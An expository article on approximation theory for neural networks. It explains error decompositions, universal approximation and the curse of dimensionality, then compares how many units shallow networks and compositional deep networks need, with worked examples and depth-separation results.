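# Training and Generalisation Error in Shallow and Deep Networks: What Approximation Theory Says About Depth

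## Shallow and deep networks, and the errors they make

A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple operation, with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using examples. Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how closely simple kinds of functions, such as polynomials or networks of a given size, can match a more complicated function. Until the 1990s, mathematicians applied it mostly to shallow networks, which have a single layer of units between input and output. Deep networks, which have several, have dominated practice since about 2012. Many have far more parameters than training examples and fit every example exactly, yet they predict well on new inputs. *An analysis of training and generalization errors in shallow and deep networks* (Mhaskar and Poggio, 2018) uses approximation theory to study this puzzle.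 Its argument depends on which kind of error is meant.

### Units, layers and depth

A unit, or neuron, takes $d$ input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ to the sum $z$. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, uses $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Early theorems mostly concern sigmoidal activations, which tend to 0 for very negative $z$ and to 1 for very large $z$.

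Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a hidden layer. A shallow network has exactly one hidden layer, and its output is a weighted sum of the $N$ units in it:

$$P(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Each unit has $d$ weights, one bias and one output coefficient, so a network of $N$ units has $N(d+2)$ parameters. Two ReLU units can represent the absolute value, since $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$.

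A deep network has two or more hidden layers, and each one after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers, but many authors also count the output layer, so their "two-layer network" is shallow.

The usual example of what a hidden layer adds is XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. A single threshold unit outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. No line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), so a single unit cannot compute XOR. A network with two hidden threshold units can. One hidden unit computes OR, the other computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1), and the output unit takes the AND of the two results.

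### Training error and generalisation error

Training starts from $M$ examples $(x_j, y_j)$, each pairing an input with a label. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) gives an example in which $x$ holds the 96 quarter-hourly temperatures of one day at one place, and the task is to predict the next day's highest temperature. This is a regression task, because the label can take any value in a range. In a classification task, the label comes from a finite list, such as the ten digits in images of handwriting. The target function $f(x)$ is the average label at input $x$, so each label equals $f(x_j)$ plus noise with mean zero.

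A loss function scores each prediction, and in regression it is usually the squared difference between prediction and label. The training error is the average loss over the $M$ examples, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. A network with zero training error interpolates the data, meaning its graph passes through every example. The generalisation error, in the statisticians' sense, is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. That distribution is unknown, so practitioners can't compute the error exactly and instead estimate it on examples kept out of training. The approximation error is the smallest distance between $f$ and any network of a given size, and it doesn't depend on the data or on how one might find that network.

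### Noise, approximation and estimation

For squared loss the generalisation error of a model $P$ splits into two terms, because the noise averages to zero at every input and the cross term drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - P(x))^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(y - f(x))^2 + \mathbb{E}\,(f(x) - P(x))^2 .$$

No model's error can fall below the noise term on the left of the sum. The other term, the excess risk, consists of the approximation error of the model family and the estimation error, which is the extra distance that arises from fitting the parameters to a finite set of noisy examples rather than to $f$ itself.

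As an example, let the target be $f(x) = x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and let every label be off by $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal chance, so that the noise term is 0.25. The model is a staircase with $N$ equal steps, which is a shallow network of $N$ threshold units. Each step covers $100/N$ of the 100 training examples, placed at random within it, and its fitted height is the average of their labels. The approximation error is $1/(12N^2)$ and the estimation error is $(N/100)\,(0.25 + 1/(12N^2))$.

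| Steps $N$ | Noise | Approximation error | Estimation error | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

A staircase with four steps has the lowest generalisation error. With a hundred steps, each step is fitted to a single example, so the training error is zero, but the staircase reproduces the noise and its generalisation error is twice the noise floor.

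Mhaskar and Poggio use "variance" to mean the noise. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) follows the bias-variance decomposition of statistics, in which variance is how much the fitted model changes from one training sample to another, and the noise is a separate, irreducible term. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) adds a source of error that the staircase lacks, which is that training a real network means solving a hard non-convex optimisation problem, and the procedure may stop short of the best fit.

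Tables like the one above are why statisticians kept the number of parameters down. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, worked out the balance for shallow sigmoidal networks. He bounded the expected squared distance between the fitted network and the target by a quantity of order

$$\frac{C^2}{N} + \frac{N d}{M}\log M ,$$

where $C$ measures how strongly the target oscillates, through its Fourier transform. More units shrink the first term and inflate the second. The best $N$ is of order $C\sqrt{M/(d \log M)}$. With ten inputs, 10,000 examples and $C = 10$, and with the constants ignored, that comes to about 100 units and 1,250 parameters. Barron noted that his restriction on $N$ obeys the old statistical rule of having fewer parameters than observations, and that the best $N$ is typically much smaller still. The textbook version was blunter: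 Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote one in which "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

### Average error and the largest error

These errors are all averages over inputs, so they can be small even when a model is far off on some inputs. Suppose a model agrees with its target everywhere except on an interval of width 0.001, where it rises linearly to 1 above the target and then falls linearly back to it. Its mean squared error is about 0.0003, but its error in the sup norm, the largest absolute difference over all inputs, is 1.

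A trained network can have a small average error and still be far off at some points. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They also proved that the gap comes from the limited information in the samples, so a better algorithm would not close it. If the target is known only to be a ReLU network with a given architecture and bounded weights, any method that guarantees a small sup-norm (maximum) error needs a number of samples exponential in the number of inputs. For 15 inputs, seven layers, weights bounded by 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, that is more samples than there are atoms in the universe. For average squared error, a number polynomial in the number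 of inputs is enough. The exponential bound is a worst-case result, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that knowing more about the target could help.

Mhaskar and Poggio define generalisation error as the largest error over all possible test points, because of how the layers of a deep network feed into one another. Suppose a network $P(P_1(x_1), P_2(x_2))$ approximates a target $f(f_1(x_1), f_2(x_2))$, with each part of the network approximating the corresponding part of the target. The outer function $f$ receives the values of $f_1$ and $f_2$, while $P$ receives the slightly different values of $P_1$ and $P_2$, which may follow a different distribution. A small average error under the first distribution does not guarantee a small one under the second, whereas a sup-norm bound covers both. With this definition, however, the error no longer splits into noise, approximation and sampling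 error. A small sup-norm error is also a stronger requirement than a small excess risk. Gühring and colleagues show that if the loss changes at most in proportion to changes in the prediction, a small sup-norm error implies a small excess risk under every distribution of inputs.

The choice of norm matters most for networks that interpolate noisy labels. We can add a spike to the four-step staircase from the table at each of the 100 examples, just tall enough to reach the label and so thin that all the spikes together cover a thousandth of the interval. The training error is then zero, and the generalisation error, on average, is still about 0.265. In the sup norm the error is at least 0.5, because the function passes through labels that lie 0.5 away from the target. The hundred-step staircase therefore predicted badly because of its shape, and zero training error alone would not have had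 that effect. *Mind the spikes* (2023) proves a general version of this for kernel methods, which build a prediction out of fixed bumps around the examples, and extends it to very wide networks. When the number of inputs stays fixed, a fit through noisy data can still converge to the target on average if and only if its derivatives are large enough, meaning that it is spiky.

### Universal approximation

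The approximation error of a shallow network can be made as small as one likes. Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) proved that for any continuous function on the unit cube and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some shallow network with a continuous sigmoidal activation stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function at every point. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved the same result differently and also allowed discontinuous activations. By 1993 it was known that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial. A polynomial activation of degree $r$ fails because the network's output is always a polynomial of degree at most $r$, however many units it has.

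Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. If shallow networks could not approximate some continuous function on the cube, functional analysis would guarantee a nonzero signed measure (a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube) against which every unit integrates to zero. A sigmoidal unit with very large weights is nearly a step across a plane, so the measure would have to be zero on every half-space. Only the zero measure has this property, which contradicts the measure being nonzero.

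This argument does not show how to construct a network or how many units it needs. Hornik and colleagues wrote that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires, or how that number grows with the number of inputs. Cybenko suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality.

### Smoothness and the curse of dimensionality

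To count the units a network needs, we have to assume something about the target function $f$. The mildest common assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that for some constant $K$, the values of $f$ at two points never differ by more than $K$ times the distance between them. Mukherjee and Talukdar show that for a function of one variable, a staircase of $K/\varepsilon$ steps, rounded up, stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function, so ten units are enough when $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

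In $d$ variables the steps become cells of a grid. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, cells of side 0.1 again give accuracy 0.1. The grid has 100 cells for two inputs, $10^{10}$ for ten, and $10^{784}$ for the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit. This exponential growth with $d$, whether in parameters or in examples, is called the curse of dimensionality.

Smooth functions need fewer cells. If $f$ has $m$ bounded derivatives, a polynomial of degree $m-1$ can replace the constant on each cell. The error then shrinks like the $m$-th power of the cell's side length, and the number of cells needed falls from about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ to about $\varepsilon^{-d/m}$. Ignoring constant factors, a function with ten inputs and five bounded derivatives needs 100 cells with 1,001 coefficients each for accuracy 0.1, instead of ten billion cells. With 784 inputs, the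 same accuracy and number of derivatives still require about $10^{157}$ cells.

The number of examples needed similarly grows with the number of inputs. Barron cites $M^{-2m/(2m+d)}$ as the best rate of decrease in mean squared error that any method can guarantee for all functions with $m$ derivatives, where $M$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of inputs. With two derivatives and one input, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples. With ten inputs it takes 11 times as many, and with a hundred inputs 67 million times as many.

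For Barron's own class of targets, those with finite $C$, the approximation error $C^2/N$ has no $d$ in the exponent, because the units' directions can be chosen to match those in which the target varies. For sums of $N$ functions fixed in advance, the squared error over the same class shrinks no faster than $N^{-2/d}$. However, $C$ itself grows exponentially with $d$ for many functions, including many products of one-variable functions. Barron remarked that networks with more than one hidden layer might do better on some of these.

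### More parameters than examples

A model is over-parametrised when it has more parameters than training examples. The reasoning behind Barron's bound implies that such a model should predict new data badly, and the hundred-step staircase, which has as many steps as examples, shows how this can happen. Large networks predict well anyway, even though they can fit randomly assigned labels.

Belkin and colleagues studied how error on new data changes as a model grows past the point where it can fit its training data exactly. They trained shallow networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, keeping the random inner weights fixed and adjusting only the output coefficients. As they added units, the error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 units, where the model could just fit the data and had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell again, to below its earlier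 minimum. Their explanation is that a larger model offers many exact fits, and that their procedure picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. On ten data points in one dimension, increasing the number of random ReLU units from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled size of the coefficient vector from about 695 to 159 and gave a visibly smoother curve.

Neither the second descent nor harmless exact fitting requires depth, since *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces both with simple linear models. The review *Deep learning* (2021) states that none of the results it covers makes a case for a benefit of depth in optimisation or generalisation. The theory of networks therefore has two questions to answer, and the answers may be unrelated. The first is when depth reduces the number of units or examples needed for a given accuracy. Mhaskar and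 Poggio hold that it does so for compositional functions, which are functions of functions. The second is why a network with more parameters than examples can fit them all and still predict well.

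## How many units shallow and deep networks need

According to Mhaskar and Poggio, a deep network needs fewer units than a shallow one when its wiring matches the structure of the target function. Mhaskar and Poggio (2016) proved the basic bounds in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, and Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) generalised them in the review *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*. Each upper bound gives a number of units that is enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$ in the sup norm, but does not by itself show that fewer units would fail.

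### Functions of functions

Their standard example has eight inputs and combines them in pairs:

$$u_1 = h_{11}(x_1,x_2),\quad u_2 = h_{12}(x_3,x_4),\quad u_3 = h_{13}(x_5,x_6),\quad u_4 = h_{14}(x_7,x_8),$$
$$v_1 = h_{21}(u_1,u_2),\quad v_2 = h_{22}(u_3,u_4),\quad f(x_1,\dots,x_8) = h_3(v_1,v_2).$$

The calculation is a binary tree of seven functions. Four take two inputs each, two more combine their results, and $h_3$ produces the output.

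More generally, a compositional function $f$ comes with a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node computes a constituent function of the values on its incoming arrows and sends the result along its outgoing arrows. The last node's value is the value of $f$. The important number is $k$, the number of arrows into a node, which is 2 everywhere in the tournament. A binary tree with $d$ inputs has $d-1$ nodes and, if $d$ is a power of two, $\log_2 d$ levels. In other graphs, one node's result may go to several later nodes.

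A graph belongs to a way of writing a function, and one function can have many. Mhaskar and Poggio (2019), in *Function approximation by deep networks*, give the formula

$$(x+1)\cosh\left(\log\frac{2+\sqrt{3-2x-x^2}}{x+1}\right),$$

which has several layers of composition and equals 2 for every $x$ between 0 and 1. They conclude that it is meaningless to ask whether a given function is compositional. Their theorems therefore concern classes: all the functions that one can build on a fixed graph from constituents of a given smoothness.

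The matching deep network has the same graph, with a small shallow network at each node. For the tournament, if each small network has $Q$ units, the three hidden layers have $4Q$, $2Q$ and $Q$ units, in that order.

### The rate for shallow networks

The bound for shallow networks is a theorem that Mhaskar proved in 1996. Suppose the activation function is infinitely differentiable and not a polynomial. Suppose also that the target has $m$ continuous derivatives, and that the maximum sizes of the function and of these derivatives add up to at most 1. Then

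$$N = O(\varepsilon^{-d/m})$$

units are enough. The exponent is the same as in the count of grid cells for smooth functions.

The proof works by making the units imitate polynomials. Take the softplus activation $\sigma(t) = \log(1+e^t)$, which is a ReLU with its corner rounded off. For a small number $s$,

$$x^2 \approx \frac{\sigma(sx) - 2\sigma(0) + \sigma(-sx)}{s^2\,\sigma''(0)}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the right-hand side stays within 0.0005 of $x^2$ for all $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and its output coefficients are 400, $-800$ and 400. A smaller $s$ makes the error arbitrarily small with the same three units, but requires larger coefficients. Four units can approximate the product $xy$ similarly, because $4xy = (x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2$.

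A shallow network with about $q^d$ units can approximate every polynomial of degree below $q$ in $d$ variables. Such polynomials come within about $q^{-m}$ of any target function with $m$ derivatives. For an error of $\varepsilon$, setting $q^{-m} = \varepsilon$ gives $q = \varepsilon^{-1/m}$, so the network needs about $q^d = \varepsilon^{-d/m}$ units.

### The rate for a tree

Each constituent function of a binary tree has only two inputs. If it has $m$ derivatives, the shallow theorem with $d = 2$ gives it a small network of about $\varepsilon^{-2/m}$ units. The tree has $d-1$ such nodes, so the deep network needs

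$$N = O\big((d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}\big)$$

units. The number of inputs has moved out of the exponent and become a factor in front. The table shows the effect for accuracy $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants.

| Inputs $d$ | Derivatives $m$ | Units, shallow network | Units, tree network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | $10^8$ | 700 |
| 8 | 2 | $10^4$ | 70 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,024 | 2 | $10^{512}$ | 10,230 |

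The networks differ even more in parameters than in units. A shallow unit on eight inputs has ten parameters and a unit in the tree has four, so in the first row the shallow network needs a billion parameters and the tree needs 2,800.

The third row shows that the advantage of depth depends on the target being rough relative to its number of inputs. With eight derivatives and eight inputs, the shallow network appears to need slightly fewer units. But ten units is not a realistic size, because the factor in front of rates for smooth functions grows exponentially with $d$, as Riekert (2023) notes in *Deep neural network approximation of composite functions without the curse of dimensionality*. The rates describe how the size grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but they are a poor guide to the size of any particular network.

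### How errors pass from node to node

The count above gave every node an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, but what matters is the accuracy of the final output. Take two levels, with target $h(h_1,h_2)$ and network $P(P_1,P_2)$, where each part of the network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding part of the target in the sup norm. Let $h$ be Lipschitz with constant $L$, taking distance as the larger of the two coordinate differences. At any input, write $a$ for the pair of true inner values $(h_1,h_2)$ and $b$ for the pair $(P_1,P_2)$ that the network computes instead. Then

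$$|h(a) - P(b)| \le |h(a) - h(b)| + |h(b) - P(b)| \le L\varepsilon + \varepsilon.$$

The Lipschitz condition gives the term $L\varepsilon$, which bounds the difference between the same outer function's values at two nearby points. The other $\varepsilon$ bounds the difference between the two outer functions at a single point. Mhaskar and Poggio call this good propagation of error, and it lets them turn any suitable theorem about shallow networks into one about deep networks.

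The proof needs the sup norm and fails with an average error. Suppose the inner function is constantly 0.5, its approximation is constantly 0.51, and the outer function is zero everywhere. Suppose the approximate outer function is also zero, except for a very thin spike of height 1 at 0.51. It has no error at 0.5, the only value the true inner function produces, and its average error over an interval is tiny. Yet the composed network outputs 1 instead of 0. In the sup norm, the spike is an error of 1, so the bound still holds.

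The Lipschitz condition keeps small errors in the inner functions from growing without limit. If the outer function is a square root and the inner value is 0.0001 instead of 0, the output is off by 0.01, a hundred times the inner error. If the outer function jumps at 0.5, an inner error of any size can move the output by the full height of the jump. Constituent functions with bounded first derivatives are always Lipschitz, so the smoothness assumption in the theorems already guarantees this condition.

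Applying the inequality level by level gives a total error of at most

$$(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{\ell-1})\,\varepsilon$$

after $\ell$ levels. The normalisation in the theorem makes the first derivatives add up to at most 1, so $L = 1$, and the three levels of the eight-variable tree triple the error of a node. To reach 0.1 at the output, each node then needs accuracy 0.033. With one derivative that takes about 900 units per node and 6,300 in all, instead of 700. The shallow count is still $10^8$.

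With larger Lipschitz constants, the growth depends on the shape of the graph. Multiplying two numbers between $-1$ and 1 has $L = 2$, and over a balanced tree the factor becomes $2^\ell - 1 = d - 1$, which is 7 for eight inputs and 1,023 for 1,024 inputs. The bound is nearly exact here, since the eight-variable tree returns about $1 + 7\delta$ if every input is 1 and every node multiplies and then adds a small $\delta$. The factor grows only in proportion to $d$ because a balanced tree has few levels. In a long chain, where each new input enters at a new level, the same $L = 2$ gives a factor of about a billion after thirty levels. The constant hidden by the $O$ notation can then bring back the curse of dimensionality.

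Riekert proved that ReLU networks can approximate certain compositions of functions with a number of parameters that grows only polynomially in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This holds in two cases. Either the number of composed functions may grow polynomially with $d$, provided that each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, or the number of functions stays fixed and their Lipschitz constants may grow polynomially. One of his examples is $\ln(x_1 + \ln(x_2 + \dots + \ln(x_d)))$ with all inputs at least 1. The logarithm has slope at most 1 there, so errors in the inner functions do not grow as they pass through the outer ones, however many there are.

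Kang and Gong (2020), in *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems*, track the errors in more detail. They give each node a constant that bounds the ratio of the change in the final output to the change in that node's value. The total error is at most the sum, over all nodes, of this constant times the node's own error. In the product of eight numbers between $-1$ and 1, changing any intermediate product by $\delta$ changes the result by at most $\delta$. If each of the seven nodes has error at most $\delta$, the total error is therefore at most $7\delta$, with no recursion needed. Nodes with larger constants need more accurate approximations, so they should get more units.

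Kang and Gong's count leaves out nodes that only add or subtract. In their model of a power system with 20 generators, the torque on each generator depends on 20 rotor angles. The formula adds up sines and cosines of the differences between pairs of angles, so every node that needs approximating has a single input, although the function has 20.

### General graphs and effective dimension

Poggio and colleagues' most general theorem lets the nodes differ. If node $v$ has $k_v$ inputs and its constituent function has $m_v$ derivatives, the deep network needs

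$$N = O\Big(\sum_v \varepsilon^{-k_v/m_v}\Big)$$

units. For the shallow network the exponent is $d/m$ as before, with $m$ the smallest of the $m_v$, because one rough constituent can make the whole function rough.

Mhaskar and colleagues draw a graph for a function of five variables. Its first four nodes compute

$$s_1 = g_1(x_1,x_2),\quad s_2 = g_2(x_2,x_3),\quad s_3 = g_3(x_3,x_4),\quad s_4 = g_4(x_4,x_5),$$

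and its output is $g_7\big(g_5(s_1,x_2,s_2),\,g_6(s_3,x_3,s_4)\big)$. Five of the nodes have two inputs, and $g_5$ and $g_6$ have three. With Lipschitz constituents and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sum is $5 \times 100 + 2 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}500$ units, against 100,000 for a shallow network. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is about two million against ten billion, and the two three-input nodes account for nearly all of the two million. The widest node sets the rate.

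A badly chosen graph can give the deep network a worse guarantee than the shallow one. Suppose $g_5$ is a function of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ but is written as $g_5(x_1, s_1, x_3, s_2, x_3)$. A node with five inputs then computes a function of three variables, and the number of units guaranteed to suffice at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000.

Poggio and colleagues call the ratio $k_v/m_v$ the effective dimension of a node. The effective dimension of a class of functions is the exponent $r$ for which $\varepsilon^{-r}$ parameters are enough for every function in the class. Their example is $|x^2 - y^2|$, which has creases along the lines $x = y$ and $x = -y$, so it is Lipschitz but not smoother. Treated as a general Lipschitz function of two variables, it has effective dimension 2, so about 10,000 parameters are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A network can also compute $t =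 x^2 - y^2$ first and then take $|t|$. The polynomial needs a fixed number of smooth units for any accuracy, and $|t|$ is a Lipschitz function of one variable, with effective dimension 1, so about 100 parameters are enough. This takes fewer parameters because it separates the rough step, which has one input, from the smooth step, which has two.

Few inputs per node are not enough by themselves. Kolmogorov and Arnold's superposition theorem shows that every continuous function of $d$ variables equals

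$$\sum_{q=1}^{2d+1} \phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d} \psi_{pq}(x_p)\Big),$$

where all the $\phi_q$ and $\psi_{pq}$ are continuous functions of one variable. On this graph the nonlinear nodes have $k = 1$ for every target whatever. If small $k$ were sufficient, the curse of dimensionality would not exist. *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations* (2022) makes this objection. The way out is that the one-variable functions in the theorem may be continuous and nothing more, so the exponent $k/m$ gives no useful bound. Mhaskar and colleagues cite a theorem of Vitushkin that limits how far one can avoid the roughness. For every $m \ge 1$, some functions with $m$ continuous derivatives are not compositions of functions of fewer variables that also have $m$ continuous derivatives. Cutting the number of inputs can therefore cost smoothness.

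### Locality and weight sharing

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, use locality, meaning each unit takes its inputs from a small window of the layer below, and weight sharing, meaning the same weights apply at every window. The tree network is an idealised convolutional network with windows of size two. Its bound uses only locality, so the seven constituent functions may all be different.

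If the target repeats the same function across each level, so that $h_{11}$ to $h_{14}$ are equal and $h_{21} = h_{22}$, a network needs to fit only three distinct functions instead of seven. With one derivative and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that reduces the 700 units with separate parameters to 300. For 1,024 inputs, there are ten distinct functions instead of 1,023. Locality saves far more, reducing $10^8$ units to 700, because it changes the exponent. Poggio and colleagues therefore credit locality with the exponential advantage, and they also tested the idea on the CIFAR-10 image set. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2019) repeats the conclusion.

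Each node in the idealised network passes on a single number, whereas layers in real convolutional networks pass on many channels. The 2017 review addresses this difference with a corollary that a shallow network computing several functions of the same inputs needs no more hidden units than it needs for one of them. All the outputs can use the same approximate polynomials, so only the number of output coefficients grows.

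In the eight-variable tree with 100 units per node, the 400 units of the first hidden layer affect the next layer only through four numbers, the outputs of $h_{11}$ to $h_{14}$. The weight matrix between the two layers has 200 rows and 400 columns, but its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most 4. Based on the corollary, Poggio and colleagues expected the weight matrices of networks in use to be rank-deficient in the same way.

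### ReLU networks

The proofs so far rely on the activation's derivatives, but the ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Rounding its corner over an arbitrarily small interval satisfies the proofs' conditions, so Poggio and colleagues expected the results to carry over to the ReLU itself. For targets with Lipschitz constant $L$, they give $O((L/\varepsilon)^d)$ units for a shallow ReLU network and $O((d-1)(L/\varepsilon)^2)$ for a tree. With $L = 1$, these match the rates for targets with one derivative.

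An approximate inner function can produce values slightly outside the range on which the next node's approximation is good. The other bounds don't address this, but the ReLU theorem in the 2016 paper does. Mhaskar and Poggio approximate each constituent function on the whole of space, with an error that may grow in proportion to the size of the input. Their theorem also shows how the number of units depends on the number of nodes, $|V|$. Splitting the permitted error among the nodes takes about $(|V|/\varepsilon)^{k/\gamma}$ units at each one, where $\gamma$, between 1 and 2, replaces $m$. For the small tree's seven nodes, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 4,900 units per node. This estimate is more cautious than the 900 found above because it adds up the errors of all seven nodes instead of following them level by level.

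For a smoother class of targets, the 2019 paper bounds the error of a shallow ReLU network of $N$ units by a constant times $N^{-2/d}$. Good propagation gives a rate of $N^{-2/k}$ for a deep network with $N$ units at each node. With 1,024 inputs and a binary tree, the rates are $N^{-1/512}$ for the shallow network and $N^{-1}$ for the deep one. Halving the error bound therefore takes twice as many units in the deep network and $2^{512}$ times as many, a 155-digit factor, in the shallow one.

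### Does the comparison show that shallow networks fail?

Poggio and colleagues call the shallow rate $\varepsilon^{-d/m}$ the best possible. For the class of all functions with $m$ derivatives, this is true among methods that describe a function by $N$ numbers, which must change continuously with the function, and then rebuild the function from them. Every such method has an error of at least order $N^{-m/d}$ on some function in the class. Mathematicians call the smallest worst-case error of such methods the nonlinear width of the class.

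The functions on a binary tree make up a small part of that class, and the width argument does not show that the hard function is one of them. Mhaskar and Poggio wrote in 2016 that a width bound shows only that there is "a possibly pathological function" that is hard to approximate. One theorem gives a guarantee for all smooth functions and the other for a special subset, so they do not establish whether a shallow network could approximate the functions in that subset with few units.

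A shallow network can compute some compositional functions with few units. The sum $x_1 + \dots + x_8$ fits the binary tree, with an addition at every node, but a shallow network computes it exactly with two ReLU units, because $t = \max(0,t) - \max(0,-t)$ for any $t$. Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that depth gives no advantage for addition and take multiplication as the typical case in which depth helps.

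The case for a general gap is less firm than some of the wording suggests. The review calls it "natural to assume" that shallow networks need exponentially many units on compositional functions, because they have no general way to exploit the composition. Its general theorem nevertheless states that the best approximating shallow network has exponential complexity. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) goes further and presents $\varepsilon^{-d}$ as the best possible bound for shallow networks on compositionally sparse functions, which are built from polynomially many constituents with few inputs each. The width argument supports this bound only for the whole smooth class.

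Even examples that look decisive need a separate proof. The review considers

$$\big(Q_1(Q_2(x_1,x_2),\,Q_3(x_3,x_4))\big)^{1024},$$

where each $Q_i$ is a polynomial of degree 2 in two variables. Multiplied out, it has degree 4,096, and a general polynomial of that degree in four variables has about $1.17 \times 10^{13}$ coefficients. All of them depend on just 18 numbers, six for each $Q_i$. A deep network can compute the three small polynomials and then square the result ten times. The authors say, however, that they have no formal proof that a shallow network cannot approximate this function well. Such proofs do exist for some other functions.

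For some targets, the gap between shallow and deep networks comes largely from the requirement of continuity. Mhaskar and Poggio report in 2019 that dropping it improves the shallow ReLU rate for 1,024 inputs from about $N^{-0.002}$ to about $N^{-0.5015}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the error then takes about four times as many units instead of $2^{512}$ times as many. The tree's rate improves only from $N^{-1}$ to $N^{-1.25}$. These targets are special because each is a weighted average of infinitely many ReLU-type units, which is close to what a shallow network computes. Mhaskar and colleagues also warn that improvements of this kind are often pure existence results, which do not show what information about the target the network uses.

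### When the network has a different graph

The guarantee for deep networks requires the network's graph to contain the function's graph. The two graphs need not match exactly, so the same network works for every function whose graph is part of the network's graph.

Adding units may not help if the network has the wrong graph. Suppose the target is $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$, but the network computes $P(P_1(x_1,x_2),\,P_2(x_3,x_4))$, where $P$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are continuous and each output one number. Let $u$ be a point on the unit circle. Moving $u$ halfway round to $-u$ flips the sign of $P_1(u) - P_1(-u)$, so by continuity this difference is zero for some $u$. For that $u$, with $(x_3,x_4)$ fixed, the network gives the same output when $(x_1,x_2) = u$ as when $(x_1,x_2) = -u$. If $(x_3,x_4) = u$, the target is 1 in the first case and $-1$ in the second, so the network is off by at least 1 in one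 of them, however many units it has. A network that pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$ can approximate the target to any accuracy with eight softplus units.

The example shows that a single fixed binary tree with one number per node cannot approximate every continuous function, although the 2017 review describes the binary-tree network as able to do so. Sums of many trees can, as the review also notes.

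A network with all possible connections between neighbouring layers contains every pairing, so it avoids the danger of a wrong one, but it has many more parameters. For eight inputs and 100 units per node, the tree network has hidden layers of 400, 200 and 100 units and 2,800 parameters, while a fully connected network with the same layers has 104,000. Poggio and colleagues point out that the larger number of parameters must then be optimised, unless the training method favours sparse solutions.

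## Functions that shallow networks provably cannot approximate cheaply

The rates for shallow networks guarantee that a certain number of units is enough, but fewer might be enough for a compositional target. A depth separation is a proof that, for a particular function, networks of one depth can approximate it with few units while shallower networks need vastly more.

### Telgarsky's sawtooth

The simplest example has a single input. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, builds it from the tent map

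$$T(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 4\max(0,x-\tfrac12).$$

Two ReLU units compute $T$ on the interval from 0 to 1. $T$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 over the second.

Composing $T$ with itself gives a sawtooth with two teeth and four linear pieces. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $T(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ traces a complete tent. As $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $T(x)$ falls back to 0, so $T(T(x))$ traces the tent again in reverse. Each further composition doubles the number of teeth and pieces, so composing $\ell$ copies of $T$ gives a sawtooth with $2^\ell$ pieces. A network with $\ell$ hidden layers of two units each computes it exactly.

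On one-dimensional input, each ReLU unit has a single kink, so a shallow network with $N$ units has at most $N+1$ linear pieces. For $\ell = 20$ the sawtooth has 1,048,576 pieces. The deep network needs 40 units and 120 parameters, while a shallow network needs at least 1,048,575 units and more than three million parameters.

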